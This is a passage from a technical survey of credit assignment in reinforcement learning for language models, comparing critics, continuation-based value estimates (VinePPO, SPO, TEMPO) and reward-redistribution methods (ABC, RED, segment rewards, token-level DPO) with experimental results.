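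If one token in a 300-token response became 50 percent more likely and the others didn't change, GRPO with a 20 percent limit would stop reinforcing that token. GSPO's ratio for the whole response would be only about 1.001, so with the same limit it would keep reinforcing every token, including the one that changed. GSPO therefore needs a much tighter limit for clipping to have any effect. Once the response reaches the limit, all its tokens stop receiving credit together.

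According to the survey, GSPO makes updates less noisy and training more stable, particularly for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only some parts of the network. After an update, a token may go through different parts, which can change its probability sharply. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, which averages out many of these jumps.

SAPO, from the Qwen developers, combines the two approaches. It replaces the hard limit with a gradual reduction in the influence of tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot, without discarding the whole response. It also treats positive and negative advantages differently.

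The name GRPO now refers to more than one way of weighting tokens. Of two papers from 2026, *A Brief Overview*, on training language models with their own outputs, gives the original version, which divides by each response's length, while *SmartThinker* uses the name for the version that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *SmartThinker* also allows the KL penalty to be zero, which removes the need to run a reference model. Knowing that a model was trained with GRPO is therefore not enough to tell whether a token in a long response received as much credit as one in a short response.

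## Estimating the value of an unfinished response

Giving every token equal credit works on average but is noisy. A training algorithm can remove much of the noise if it is given the value of each prefix, which is the average score the model would get by finishing the response from there many times. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a token's credit is the change in value it causes, and a reasoning step's credit is the change over the whole step. In the Canberra example, the value is 0.5 at the start, 1 after "Canberra" and still 1 after the punctuation, so "Canberra" gets +0.5 and the punctuation gets 0.

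The algorithm has to estimate these values. It can train a critic to predict them, or it can have the model finish the response several times from the same prefix and average the scores.

### How a critic learns

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model or of the fine-tuned language model. Once the policy has written a response of T tokens and received a score R, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

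$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_t)-R\big)^2$$

When the final score is the only reward and γ and λ are both 1, the value loss uses that score as the target for every prefix of the response, although the prefixes' true values may differ a great deal.

A single response's score is a poor estimate of a prefix's value. If the model would solve a problem from a certain prefix 60 percent of the time, the critic's target is 1 in some responses and 0 in others. Predicting 0.6 minimizes the average squared error, but the critic would need to see the prefix many times to learn this directly, and most prefixes occur only once in training.

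In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare each prompt to a separate environment with its own distribution of responses. A critic trained on one set of prompts may predict poorly on new ones, and it often has only about eight responses per prompt to learn from. The critic also needs a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its optimizer at 112 gigabytes for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

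### How λ affects long responses

Generalized advantage estimation commonly sets λ to 0.95. With this setting, the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage estimate for a token 100 steps before the end. At 1,000 steps, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The estimated advantage of an early token therefore depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

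This would be harmless if the critic were accurate, because the change in its prediction at a token would already be the correct credit. But PPO normally uses the same λ to calculate the critic's targets. In a long response, the target for an early prefix consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, so information about the final score takes many updates to reach early prefixes, as it did on the ten-state chain.

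*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used PPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. λ was 0.95, and the critic started as a copy of a reward model. The model's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell as soon as training began. The checker scored only the final answer, so the reward did not favor short responses.

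Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to how the critic was initialised. A reward model tends to score unfinished responses low, as in the summarisation example. If the critic starts as a copy of that model, its predictions rise throughout the response, whatever the language model writes. If the prediction rises by 0.02 at every token, then with λ at 0.95 these increases add up to a false advantage of about 0.4 for tokens far from the end, and less for tokens near it. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias in favour of earlier tokens taught the language model to stop sooner.

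### VC-PPO and VAPO

VC-PPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning begins, it keeps the policy fixed and trains the critic on the full returns of the policy's responses. During reinforcement learning, it uses a λ of 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the advantages that update the policy. Yuan and colleagues note that the usual λ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where many rewards add noise to the return. A response with one reward at the end does not have this problem, so the critic can learn from the full return.

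They tested VC-PPO on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6 percent of the problems, GRPO 35.8 percent and VC-PPO 41.9 percent. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO solved 38.9 percent and VC-PPO 48.8 percent. The paper's main reported improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0 percent, appears to compare PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. After the critic's extra training, responses no longer collapsed in length, which supports the explanation.

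The best λ for the policy was slightly below 1. VC-PPO solved 41.3 percent of the problems with λ at 0.95 and 41.9 percent at 0.99, but only 29.4 percent at 1. Ahmadian et al. and Kazemnejad et al. had both found that PPO worked best with λ at 1, but they used shorter responses and did not prepare the critic this way. A likely reason is that a lower λ relies more on the critic, which helps only if the critic is good enough.

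When λ is below 1, the estimate includes the critic's predictions at later prefixes as well as at the current one. The later predictions depend on the token the model chose, so errors in them can favour the wrong token. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can be used with any λ for the policy without adding bias, but this is true only of the prediction at the current prefix, which acts as a baseline.

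Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and added five more. One of them adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives a λ of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The estimate then extends over roughly the next 5 percent of the response, whatever its length. The final score still has a weight of only one or two billionths at the first token. Credit for early tokens therefore still depends on the critic, which is trained on the final score with its own λ of 1.

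The table shows AIME 2024 scores for models trained from the same Qwen2.5 model. Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time from the full method.

| Method | Score, percent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

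The three changes involving the critic and λ made the largest differences. VAPO's score of 60 also shows that a method with a critic can beat a strong method without one on long reasoning. How much of the ten-point lead over DAPO came from the critic is unclear, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. Without that addition, VAPO scored 54.

### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with continuations. Their method, VinePPO, divides each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation marks, and keeps formulas whole. At each boundary, it feeds the prefix back to the current policy, which writes K continuations, nine by default. The average of their scores is the estimated value of the prefix:

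$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

The credit for a step that leads from prefix s to prefix s′ is

$$\hat A = r + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

Here r is zero for every step except the last, where r is the response's own score and no value follows it. Every token in a step gets the same credit, and PPO then updates the policy as usual. VinePPO discards the continuations after using them to estimate values.

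In one problem, the model had to find the vertex of the parabola y = −3x² − 30x − 81. It decided to complete the square, which scored +0.2, and wrote out the new equation, which scored +0.5. The other six steps in its response scored 0 because they did not change the model's chance of success. In another problem, the model had to find g(4) from formulas for f(x) and g(f(x)). It set x to 4 when it should have set f(x) to 4, and that step scored −0.6.

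The estimates are correct on average for any number of continuations, but they are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an average of nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24. In an easy problem about adding fractions, one step received a credit of −0.3 and the next received +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues acknowledge that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. Noise often produces such pairs because an estimate that is too low at the boundary between two steps reduces the credit for the first and increases the credit for the second by the same amount.

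The VinePPO paper trained RhoMath, with 1.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion, on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets, limiting responses to 1,024 tokens. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO for both models on both sets, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. The paper tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, changing only the value estimates, so the comparison with PPO isolates the effect of better credit assignment.

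On MATH, an average training step took longer with VinePPO than with PPO: 380 seconds instead of 80 for the small model, and 583 instead of 312 for the large one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer steps that it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. The researchers also tried one, three and nine continuations per prefix with the small model, and nine gave the best accuracy and the fastest progress per hour.

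### How well critics distinguish between steps

Researchers can also use continuations to test a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each of many prefixes and treated the averages as the true values. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to about 65 percent, while VinePPO's estimates were accurate 70 to 90 percent of the time. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost never succeeded.

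A critic could still be useful if it ranked the options correctly. To test this, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked how often the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the critic stayed near the 20 percent expected from guessing, and it improved only slightly. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy, which suggests that the steps differed enough for a better method to tell them apart.

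The same critics explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the values, a common sign of good training. A critic can do this by learning which problems are hard, without learning which steps help to solve them. The critics' errors also grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic recognises common openings from its training data but cannot generalise to the more varied text that follows. By contrast, estimates from continuations became more accurate later in a response, because fewer outcomes remained possible.

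### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues examined this weakness in newer models. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. To check the smaller model's critic, they took 64 responses and sampled 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in every response.

The values estimated from continuations often jumped or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly moved, or sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

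The same problem appeared in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid and tries to avoid holes. The researchers could compare the critic's predictions with known values there. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. Flattening therefore also affects classic environments, at least when they have many states and a single reward at the end.

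One cause that Li and colleagues propose follows from the critic's loss. If v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes differences between predictions in the same response. Suppose a response scores 1 and has two prefixes, with true values of 0.5 and 0.9. Predicting those values gives a loss of 0.13, while predicting 0.7 for both gives 0.09. This would not matter with unlimited data, because the true values have the lowest average loss over all the ways a response might end. But a critic trained on each prefix only once can reduce its loss on the training responses by making its predictions within a response more similar.

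The other proposed cause is that neighbouring prefixes, which differ by one token, have similar representations in the critic and push its parameters in similar directions. Thousands of tokens in one response therefore provide much less information than thousands of independent examples would, and updating on all of them makes the critic's predictions for nearby prefixes more alike.

To reduce both effects, Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three points in each response, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, plus a fourth at 95 percent for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicted a value at every token, and the policy update did not change. At the first three points, the critic's squared error within responses fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent, respectively. The critic was trained at these same points, so it may have improved less elsewhere.

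The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other reasoning tasks.

| Model and tasks | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the sparsely trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion, other tasks | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion, other tasks | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

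The gain on mathematics was about eight points for the smaller model but only two for the larger one. Further tests on the smaller model also leave some doubt about the explanation. Training the critic at three random points gave 36.6 percent accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, although such points are usually hundreds of tokens apart in a long response and so should also reduce both proposed causes. Training the critic near the end of the response seems to matter separately. Leaving out the point at 95 percent lowered accuracy only from 45.6 to 44.1 percent, but it raised the rate of repetitive text from 1 to 18 percent.

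### Segments and trees

VinePPO uses many of its continuations on steps that hardly change the value. Guo and colleagues try to place the boundaries where the value is likely to change. Their method, segment policy optimization (SPO), divides the response so that each segment contains the same number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability, five in their main experiment. It uses these uncertain tokens because a nearly certain token has an advantage near zero. It then estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does, and gives the segment's credit only to the uncertain tokens.

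With the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath model, SPO solved 56.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems and GRPO solved 45.7 percent. SPO also beat VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Placing a boundary after every five uncertain tokens worked much better than after every hundred, but placing one after every two was only slightly better than every five. Most of the benefit of more precise credit was therefore available with segments much longer than a single token.

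Much of the improvement was possible without continuations. When Guo and colleagues changed GRPO to give credit only to the uncertain tokens, its accuracy rose from 45.7 to 53.6 percent, closing about 70 percent of the gap to SPO. All the uncertain tokens in a response still shared one weight, but the predictable tokens no longer added noise. The result comes from one small model on school mathematics, but the change takes almost no effort to try.

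For longer responses, SPO saves text by sampling a tree. On GSM8K, the model writes six different openings of 30 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 30 tokens, and then finishes each of the 36 resulting prefixes six times, producing 216 complete responses. The value of an opening is the average score of the 36 responses that begin with it, and its credit is that value minus the average for all six openings. SPO compares later segments with their alternatives in the same way. It can train on every part of the tree instead of discarding continuations as VinePPO does. Sharing openings also reduces the text the model writes, from 43,200 tokens for 216 separate 200-token responses to 31,500 for the tree.

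Guo and colleagues tested the tree method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They trained it with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, then 4,000. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems it answered correctly under different token limits during the test.

| Limit in tokens | Before training | GRPO | SPO with trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
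| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model is allowed much longer responses, and with 500 problems a difference of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. SPO mainly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens. That is valuable because long responses take more compute, but the experiment provides little evidence that the model learned to solve harder problems.

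TEMPO, the method in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025), estimates the value of a prefix without extra sampling. It arranges the responses that GRPO already samples for a prompt into a tree according to their shared openings. The value of a prefix is the average score of the responses that begin with it. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and four of the eight begin with "Let", of which three are correct. The value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after "Let", so that token gets additional credit of 0.25. Where the responses do not branch, the value stays the same, and the update is the same as in GRPO.

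This uses about as much compute as GRPO, but the tree branches only where the sampled responses diverge. Because they are sampled independently, they may diverge within a few words. Once a response no longer shares its prefix with any other, its estimated value is its own score, so the tree cannot show which of its later steps mattered.

### Returning to the same state

All methods that use continuations assume that feeding a prefix back to the model restores its earlier state. In the token-level view, that state is the sequence of tokens, which the software may not reproduce exactly. If it stores the prefix as text and tokenizes it again, it may split a word differently, especially when the prefix ends in the middle of one. Saving the token sequence avoids this problem. Even with identical tokens, recomputing the prefix in a different batch can change rounding and slightly alter the next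 token's probabilities, but these small differences should have little effect on an average over continuations.

Different sampling settings can cause larger errors, because the continuations then measure the value of a different policy. The length limit is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues allowed each continuation up to 8,192 tokens, which was the limit for an entire response during training. A continuation from a prefix of 6,000 tokens could therefore use up to 8,192 more tokens to reach an answer, when the original response had only 2,192 left. This could make the values of late prefixes look higher than they were in training.

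### When continuations are worth the cost

Sampling K continuations from each of S evenly spaced points in a response of L tokens requires about KSL/2 extra tokens. With nine continuations from each of ten points, the extra text is about 45 times as long as the response. A method that gives every token equal credit could use the same number of tokens to sample 45 more complete responses.

For a 300-token response, the extra text is 13,500 tokens. Generating it takes about half a second at 30,000 tokens per second, the highest speed Kazemnejad and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. For a 10,000-token response, ten points require 450,000 extra tokens, or 15 seconds, but each segment is then 1,000 tokens long. Keeping segments at 30 tokens, as in the 300-token response, would require 333 points and about 15 million extra tokens. That would take more than eight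 minutes for one response, and a training batch contains hundreds. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their tests on long reasoning because they considered it impractical there.

Continuations of short chat responses take little compute to generate, but they also offer less to gain. Suppose a friendlier word raises the expected score from a reward model by 0.05, and the scores of different continuations have a standard deviation of 1. To measure that difference with a standard error half its size, the algorithm needs 3,200 continuations from each of the two prefixes. In mathematics, a decisive step may raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, and nine continuations are often enough to detect that. Equal credit already works well for short chat responses when training starts from a good model, and neither Kazemnejad and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested continuations with a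 reward model. For ordinary chat, equal credit with several responses per prompt is therefore more sensible.

The case for continuations is strongest for responses that are a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long, can be checked by a program, and have outcomes decided by a few steps. In this range, VinePPO did better than PPO and SPO did better than GRPO, even counting the extra time spent on sampling.

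When a response has 10,000 tokens or more, equal credit spreads one score over a very large number of choices, so better credit assignment could help more, but sampling continuations from every step takes too much compute. A critic can estimate the value of every prefix of a response in one pass, and Yue and colleagues obtained strong results on long reasoning with a carefully trained critic. Sampling continuations from a few widely spaced points is still practical, and could test whether the critic's estimates drop when a solution goes wrong.

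## Inferring token credit from a judgment of the whole response

Estimating the value of a prefix with a critic or with continuations takes many scored responses. Several methods instead infer token credit from the existing reward model or from the comparisons it was trained on. They turn the single score into a reward for every token or segment and pass these rewards to PPO. This applies reward redistribution, the idea behind RUDDER, to text.

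### Many splits fit the same comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues score a response by summing its token rewards and use that score in the Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with the rewards for the steps of a clip. The prediction depends only on the totals, so any number of comparisons between finished responses cannot distinguish two sets of token rewards that give every response the same total.

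In the Canberra example, "Canberra" scores 1 and "Sydney" scores 0, whatever the punctuation. All three splits give the right total for each of the four responses.

| Split | Reward for the city | Reward for the punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 1 after "Canberra", 0 after "Sydney" |
| Everything at the city | 1 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" | 0 |
| Too much at the city | 3 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" | −2 after "Canberra", 0 after "Sydney" |

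Ordinary RLHF uses the split that puts all the reward at the end. The split that rewards the city looks right, and the one that gives 3 and then takes 2 back looks absurd, but people's choices are equally consistent with all of these splits.

Unlike the Atari clips, the responses always start at the prompt and run to the end, so overlapping comparisons cannot narrow down how to split the credit among tokens. A neural network is more likely to learn some splits than others because it gives similar outputs for similar texts, but that bias comes from the network and its training, not from the human comparisons.

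### What redistribution can change

Suppose a split keeps every response's total the same. Let Φ(s) be the reward it has paid by the time the model reaches prefix s, minus what the original reward has paid by then. Since a prefix contains every earlier token, it determines Φ, provided that each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. The new reward is then

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

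Φ is zero at the prompt and again at the end, when both versions have given the same total reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that rewards of this form, known as *potential-based reward shaping*, leave the best policy unchanged. For text, this is because every response keeps its total reward, so every policy keeps its expected total. Adding the same constant to the totals of all responses to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged.

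Redistribution therefore cannot correct errors in the reward model's score.

It can change how noisy training is. Leaving aside the KL penalty, if the discount and λ are both 1 and V′ is a critic trained on the new rewards, the weight on token t is

$$\sum_{k\ge t} r'_k - V'(s_t) = R - \big(\Phi(s_t)+V'(s_t)\big)$$

The split has already assigned Φ(s_t) to earlier tokens, so the remaining return is R − Φ(s_t). Φ(s_t) acts as a baseline because it depends on the prefix and not on the next token.

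Without a critic or any other baseline, all three splits in the table change the city parameter by +0.25 on average and the punctuation parameter by zero. But a poor split can be noisier than no split. The variance of the punctuation parameter's change is 0.125 when the whole reward comes at the end, 0 when it comes at the city, and 0.5 when the split assigns too much reward and later subtracts some of it.

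With an accurate critic, all three splits give the same weights. The critic predicts only the reward still to come, so Φ + V′ always equals the ordinary value of the prefix. More generally, for any λ, training on the split rewards with critic V′ gives the same advantages as training on the original reward with critic Φ + V′. Redistribution therefore amounts to giving PPO a critic that already contains Φ, which helps to the extent that Φ estimates the value better than the critic would have alone. In their usual form, methods such as RLOO and GRPO gain nothing from a split, because they sum the reward over the whole response and then give every token the same weight.

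### Attention weights

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which uses the reward model's attention weights to split its score among the tokens of the response. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer updates a token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The attention weights are the weights in this average, and they are positive and add up to 1. The reward model's score is computed from the last token's representation, so that token's attention weights indicate which parts of the response the score drew on. ABC averages these weights over the last layer's parallel attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response alone, and gives token t the reward α_t R, where α_t is its rescaled weight and R is the score. This takes almost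 no extra computation.

The total reward stays the same, but each token's reward is computed from the finished response, so it depends on what the model wrote later. The sum of the earlier tokens' rewards therefore contains information about later tokens and is not a valid baseline.

Suppose "Canberra." and "Canberra!" both score 1, but the reward model puts 20 percent of its attention on the period in the first and 80 percent on the exclamation mark in the second. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward, which are 0.2 for the period and 0.8 for the exclamation mark, so it makes the exclamation mark more likely. It would do this even if "Canberra!" scored only 0.9. The paper's proof that ABC is potential-based shaping avoids this problem by assuming that the prefix determines the finished response. That assumption holds if the model always writes its most likely token,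 but during PPO training the model samples its tokens.

The researchers tested ABC on writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and answering single messages with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They compared it with the usual reward at the end of the response and with a uniform split, which gives each token an equal share of the score. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

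| Task | ABC | Reward at the end | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary RLHF's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, the uniform split achieved 86 percent of ABC's improvement, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. An automatic judge preferred the ABC dialogue model's responses to those of the ordinary RLHF model 69 percent of the time, but the researchers do not report the same comparison for the uniform split.

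The pattern was similar for longer film reviews. As the researchers raised the required length from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, training with the reward at the end became increasingly unstable, while all the methods that spread the reward out stayed stable. A likely reason is that spreading the reward gives every token a nearby signal, even before the critic has learned to predict the final score. The researchers did not search widely for better settings, so ordinary RLHF might also have stayed stable on longer reviews with more tuning.

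Another weakness is that every token's reward has the same sign as the score. An error in a good response therefore gets a positive reward, and a large one if the reward model put a lot of attention on it. The researchers suggest that other attribution methods could distinguish helpful from harmful tokens but would require more computation.

### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the fact that a reward model can output a number after every token. The reward for a token is the change in that number:

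$$r'_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

In the paper's example, a reply confirming that Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest share of that score. Tokens that lower the score get a negative reward, which ABC cannot assign when the whole response's score is positive.

RED's rewards add up to the response's score minus the score for the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it does not change the goal. Each reward also depends only on the text so far, so RED is exact potential-based shaping.

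The reward model's scores for unfinished text are usually not valid, which is a problem for RED. In the summarisation example, the scores rose sharply between the start and end of the response. RED would turn most of that rise into positive rewards even if the response were mediocre. With a discount of 1 and a critic that starts at zero, RED's first update is the same as that of ordinary PPO with a critic copied from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues blamed that initialisation for shrinking responses in long reasoning. The critic can learn to offset these errors, but until it does, RED has the same bias towards early tokens.

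Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on Nectar, a question-answering dataset, and on summaries of Reddit posts. RED raised the average score from the reward model in all six comparisons. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Questions, PPO | Questions, RED | Summaries, PPO | Summaries, RED |
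|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | +2.0 | +39.0 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | +12.5 | +13.0 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +6.5 | +5.0 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The percentages come in steps of 0.5, which suggests about 200 prompts and a standard error of 5 to 7 points for each entry. Only the 37-point gain for LLaMA on questions is clearly too large to be explained by chance. For Llama 3 on questions, RED raised the reward model's score from 3.97 to 5.63 but hardly changed the margin in GPT-4's judgments. Shaping can only be expected to help the policy earn a higher score from the reward model, and it did that here.

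In the same experiments, ABC scored below ordinary PPO on questions with both LLaMA and Llama 3, and with Llama 3 it ended slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not capture what contributed to the score.

They also tested how much accuracy matters by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and subtracting the sum of the noise from the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the variation among a response's token rewards, RED did better than a single reward at the end. Together with the uniform split's result in dialogue, this suggests that some of the benefit comes from receiving rewards earlier, even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens.

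Training can produce a different policy even when the best policy is unchanged. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harm score. Adding RED to PPO raised this combined measure on test prompts from 0.50 to 0.65. Adding RED to RLOO lowered it from 0.24 to 0.11, below the 0.28 of the model before reinforcement learning, because the harm score rose more than the helpfulness score.

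### Learned segment rewards

ABC and RED use a reward model trained to score complete responses. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a new reward model to score short segments. They argue that single tokens are too small to judge, because many are word fragments whose contribution depends on what follows.

A segment begins wherever the fine-tuned model is very uncertain about the next token, and continues through the more predictable tokens that follow, sometimes for about twenty tokens. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores replaces the response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The only human data are comparisons of whole responses.

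PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, not their average. A response with two segments that score 1 each has a higher average than one with four segments that score 0.8 each, but a lower sum, 2 against 3.2. The method therefore does not preserve total reward, so the goal changes.

Comparisons cannot determine how much length should affect the reward. Adding 0.5 to every segment's score raises every response's average by 0.5 and does not change the predicted choices, but it increases the total reward used in PPO by 0.5 for each segment the model writes. To address this, Yin and colleagues normalise the rewards. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of segment scores as functions of how far through a response the segment comes, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.

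The choice of normalisation greatly affects performance on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The score is a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. A Phi-3-mini model with 3.8 billion parameters scored 31.05 percent with the proposed normalisation, 19.64 percent with none, and 17.34 percent with a single mean and standard deviation for all segments.

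The next table uses the same measure to compare rewards for units of different sizes. For each size, the researchers trained a reward model and then ran PPO.

| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89 | 14.93 | 16.31 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |

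Segment rewards did best with all three models, but rewarding units smaller than the whole response did not always help. With Phi-3-mini, sentence rewards gave 25.56 percent, less than whole-response rewards. Token rewards also did worse than whole-response rewards with that model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, winning 27.2 percent of comparisons instead of 31.3 percent.

When Yin and colleagues used the segment model but gave its average score as a reward at the end of the response, the win rate was 27.15 percent, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. Better scores alone therefore do not explain the gain. But rewarding each segment changes both when the reward arrives and what training maximizes, which becomes the sum of the scores instead of their average. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

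With an ordinary reward model scoring segments, the win rate fell to 14.39 percent and the average response shrank from 2,164 characters to 691. If PPO added up raw scores for unfinished text, which are often low, each further segment would have lowered the total, so stopping early would have earned more reward. RED also applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, but it uses only the differences between successive scores as rewards, so the low intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up.

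### Direct preference optimization, token by token

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the policy's own probabilities as the score of a response:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

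Training adjusts the policy so that these scores fit people's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO treats the whole response as one action, but the response's score is a sum over tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues ask what the terms of that sum mean.

They start from the best policy π* under the KL penalty and show that, for every token,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

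where V* is the value under π*, including the penalty. The right-hand side is the reward plus the change in value, which is the token's advantage. It is also potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential.

Suppose the reference model in the Canberra example writes each city half the time and β is 1. The best policy writes "Canberra" 73 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is log(0.73/0.5), or +0.38, for "Canberra" and −0.62 for "Sydney". The probabilities of the punctuation marks do not change, so each gets 0. These numbers match the changes in V*, which is 0.62 at the prompt, 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney".

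DPO arrives at a single split because the probabilities of the next token must add up to 1 after every prefix. A policy could not represent the split that gives "Canberra" extra credit and takes 2 back at the punctuation, because the period and the exclamation mark would both have to become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, despite this restriction, any set of token rewards has a corresponding policy whose log-ratios predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

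This result applies to a policy that fits the preferences exactly. On a single training pair, however, DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with equal weight and lowers that of every token in the rejected one. If the responses share an opening, the increases and decreases for its tokens cancel, as they do in RLOO with two responses. DPO can locate credit more precisely only by averaging over many pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the precision it reaches depends on the training data.

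The researchers illustrate the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a person asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios marked both errors and stayed similar for the other tokens. The model identified the second error even though the text before it already contained the first.

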